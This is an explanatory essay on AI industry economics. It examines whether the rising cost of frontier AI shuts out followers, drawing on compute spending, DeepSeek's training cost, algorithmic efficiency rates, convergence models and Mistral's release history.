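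The companies closest behind the leader have also changed. Meta was two points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index in July 2024 and more than ten behind in April 2025, when it released Llama 4. A year later, it was back within three points with a closed model called Muse Spark. Mistral, in which Schmidt has invested, roughly matched GPT-4o in 2024, but its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, was ten points behind o3. Medium 3 was a mid-sized model, so this comparison somewhat overstates Mistral's decline. Lag estimates use whichever follower is best at the time, so they can stay steady while most other followers fall behind. The best follower was Meta in 2024, then DeepSeek, and more recently Moonshot or Z.ai.

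Much of the new competition has come from China. CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model in November 2025 and found it still behind the American leaders, but noted that more Chinese companies were reaching the front of the open-weight field. All seven companies near the top in May 2026 were American or Chinese.

Universities, small firms and most countries can use strong models but can't build them. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. By September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best model that could run on a single server was ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best on a single graphics processor was 23 below. A university can therefore run a model fairly close to the frontier, but that doesn't let it reproduce the work. According to Fudan University, developers released everything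 needed for reproduction for only four of the 95 notable models that the AI Index counted for 2025. A Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its data and code, but public efforts like this one are not competing for the top of these rankings.

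## Does the cost of frontier AI shut others out?

High costs now keep nearly everybody from being first to a new level of capability, but they haven't kept well-funded followers from reaching the same level some months later. Schmidt never set out his reasoning step by step. Pieced together from the Stanford class, it seems to be:

1. More capable models need more compute, meaning computing power.
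2. More compute needs more capital.
3. Few companies can raise that much capital.
4. Therefore the leaders draw away from everybody else.

The premises are mostly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because copying the leaders may get cheaper fast enough for others to keep up.

### What the leaders spend

Spending has risen about as steeply as the big companies told Schmidt it would. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is 84% of the roughly $250 billion they spent in all of 2024. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total. These totals overstate the cost of building frontier models, since they include Amazon's warehouses and the data centers that run ordinary cloud services.

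Anthropic is a better guide because AI models are its whole business. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) cites the company's prospectus, which shows that Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure under contracts lasting up to 20 years. That is well above the $300 billion Schmidt attributed to Altman.

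The cost of training a single model is harder to establish, because labs rarely publish it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) suggests that many important models cost much less. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high.

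*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys about 10^17 operations on 2021 hardware and that this number grows 1.4-fold each year. At that rate, a dollar would buy 5.4 × 10^17 operations in 2026, so 10^26 operations would cost roughly $190 million, or 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. But Kaplan wrote "most" models, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Ten times as many operations would still cost less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent that quarter.

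Much of the rest goes to serving customers and running experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which progress in AI software is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. A lab with ten times the research compute and the same staff would progress 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are rough, but the model shows how Kaplan can also call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab needs compute to try many ideas, most of which fail, before the training run that works.

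### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek's best-known number is the price of one such run. Its technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, counts 2.788 million hours of use on Nvidia's H800 chips and assumes a rent of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. DeepSeek states in the report that this excludes earlier research and experiments. The total also excludes salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. In January 2025, many people compared this figure with an American lab's annual budget, which covers the spending of a whole company.

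Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that month in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions, and that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models that were seven to ten months older. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling about fourfold a year and that V3 was somewhat weaker than the American models, so training it for an eighth of their cost would have fit the trend. He also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion.

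Amodei was running a competitor and arguing for tighter export controls, but his distinction between the cost of a training run and the cost of running a company is sound. His reply also counts against Schmidt's conclusion, because if costs normally fall fourfold each year, anyone who can raise a quarter of what the leader spent on a model can match that model a year later.

### Who can raise the money?

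Inflection, the fourth name on Schmidt's 2023 list, is the clearest example of a company shut out by rising costs. It lost its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. Schmidt, one of its investors, said it had been unable to raise "the tens of billions" it needed. This is plausible, although Inflection was well funded by the standards of the time. It had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, partly in cloud credits, which was three times what Anthropic spent on compute that year. If Schmidt is right, Inflection couldn't persuade investors to pay for the much larger costs ahead.

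Anthropic was a young company with no other business to fund it, but it persuaded larger companies to back it. According to Forlini, Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, supply it with compute, buy its models and compete with it. A lab can therefore reach the frontier on other companies' capital if they expect to profit from it.

Sales now cover a good part of the cost of frontier AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The constraint described in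 the third premise is therefore weaker for the companies already at the top, but it may be stronger for newcomers, who have to compete with labs that can pay for new compute out of sales.

Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese labs, particularly startups, were short of compute because of export controls and limited capital (Chan, 2026). Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chan's testimony supports Schmidt's claim that money matters, but it doesn't show how much money matters, because a Chinese lab with unlimited funds still couldn't legally buy the best American chips.

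### How followers catch up

Training gets cheaper mainly because people find better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of capability takes about a sixth as much compute a year later. According to Epoch AI, the method places models on a single scale of capability, then uses data on their training compute to separate gains due to more compute from gains due to better software. The result depends on estimates of training compute, so the true rate may be different if Kaplan is right that these have been too high for Claude.

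With a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, even a large advantage in compute gives only a short lead. Suppose a follower has one-tenth of the leader's compute, both compute budgets grow fourfold a year, and new methods spread at once. The follower's effective compute then grows 24-fold a year, so it reaches the leader's current level in ln 10 / ln 24 years, or about nine months. Doubling the leader's advantage to twentyfold adds less than three months to the lag. By the same arithmetic, the difference between Alibaba's and Microsoft's budgets corresponds to a lag of about six months, which is within the range that tests have found, although neither company's budget is purely for training.

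But a follower whose budget doesn't grow would take about 15 months to match the leader's current model, and each subsequent year's model would take it about nine months longer than the one before. So the leaders pull away from a university with a fixed budget, even while Alibaba or Moonshot stays within months of them.

Many new methods spread quickly because developers publish papers and researchers change jobs. Chan gives several examples from China. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. DeepSeek found a way for a model to decide with less computation which parts of a long text to attend to, and Z.ai adopted it. Alibaba and Moonshot store their models' parameters as less precise numbers, which saves memory and computing time, although reducing the precision too far makes a model worse.

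Some methods improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If many real methods work like this, followers gain less from each published idea than the leaders do, and the nine-month figure above is too low.

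Followers can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The leading American labs say that Chinese companies do this on a large scale, in violation of the labs' terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns, in which networks of accounts hid who was behind them. The three labs now share information to stop these campaigns.

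Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges, less than 1%, to DeepSeek. A small number of well-chosen exchanges could still be valuable, so the low share doesn't show how much DeepSeek gained. Chan told the committee that the campaigns were serious but did not fully explain China's progress, since distillation can improve a model only so much and American researchers recognize the Chinese labs' own innovations. He thought the labs had probably stayed close through a mix of efficiency, distillation, smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

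Distillation complicates Schmidt's argument. The leading lab pays to discover a capability, then sells access to it, which gives followers outputs they can train their own models on. A lab can avoid this by keeping its best model to itself, but then it earns nothing directly from that model.

### Two theories about where this leads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that cheaper training helps both leaders and followers. In the paper's model, a dollar buys more operations as hardware gets cheaper, and better algorithms get more performance from each operation. These improvements have an "access effect", since more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also have a "performance effect", since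 anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. That includes the biggest spenders, so they keep finding new capabilities first and everyone else gets them later.

Pilz and colleagues add that leaders have historically raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, both of which would widen the lead. This is close to Schmidt's view, but they say the leaders keep their advantage only if performance has no ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them brings almost no improvement.

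Gundlach and colleagues expect convergence instead. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and use a formula fitted to earlier models:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower. The paper compares a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies that spending by 3.57 each year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold.

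With those values, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is by then spending about $340 million on each model and the meek developer is still spending $1,000. After twenty years it is about 0.01. But the time lag keeps growing. After ten years, the meek model is only as good as the leader's was nearly five years earlier, and this lag no longer matters much only because both models are approaching the lowest possible loss.

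The two papers therefore agree that followers improve and that leaders stay ahead. They differ on whether the performance people care about has a ceiling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include all three from the *Meek Models* paper, shows why this matters when a leader and a follower both increase their compute exponentially, but the follower does so more slowly. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between them must eventually vanish. If it has no limit, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute, which is extremely slow.

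Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and one that errs on 0.5% has the same chance at 138 steps. If their error rates fall to 0.1% and 0.01%, the gap in their accuracy on a single step shrinks from half a percentage point to less than a tenth, but the tasks they have an even chance of finishing grow to about 693 and 6,931 steps. Someone who checks the work after every step will hardly notice which model they have, but someone who wants to hand over a month's work will pay a lot for the better one.

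Fogelson and colleagues expect AI capabilities to converge in some fields but not in others. Chess has already converged for practical purposes, since any cheap phone can beat the world champion. It is less clear that performance has a ceiling in long software projects or attacks on a defended network, where a small edge may decide who wins. Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that their argument holds for contests of this kind, or for models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) instead of by imitating human text. The frontier labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

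The *Meek Models* paper gives mixed evidence on whether the gap is closing. The best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up quickly with the best at any price. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. A growing gap would still be consistent with their model, in which the gap rises before it falls. Schmidt could therefore have been right about what he saw in 2024 but wrong about what would happen later.

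### Mistral and the missing consolidation

Schmidt based a forecast about Mistral on his cost argument. He told the students that the company had produced its "second version" but that its third model "is likely to be closed because it's so expensive", according to Scraps from the Loft. Mistral needed revenue, he said, and could not give the model away. The forecast is fairly easy to check against several later releases, though it isn't clear which model he would have counted as the third.

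| Mistral model | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Large | February 2024 | Closed |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | Open weights, free for any use |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | Open weights for research, paid license for commercial use |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Open weights, free for any use |

Mistral had kept a model closed before Schmidt spoke, and it released Mixtral 8x22B openly the week of the class. He was right that Mistral would hold some models back to earn money. But cost doesn't explain which ones, since it kept the mid-sized Medium 3 closed and then gave away Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. By then investors led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had put €1.7 billion into the company, so it didn't have to rely on sales alone.

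Companies can also compete by giving models away. Chan noted that closed models had brought American companies far more revenue, while open ones had made Chinese companies popular with cost-conscious developers. Companies behind the frontier therefore have a reason to publish models that are expensive to develop, at least while someone is willing to fund them.

The group of companies near the top has grown, whereas it should have shrunk if costs were shutting others out. Inflection's fate looked like the start of a consolidation, but Nathan Lambert remarked in July 2026 that the predicted consolidation had not arrived. It could still come as spending rises. Anthropic's commitments include $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, and a company that wants to stay within a year of Anthropic will need some fraction of that money.
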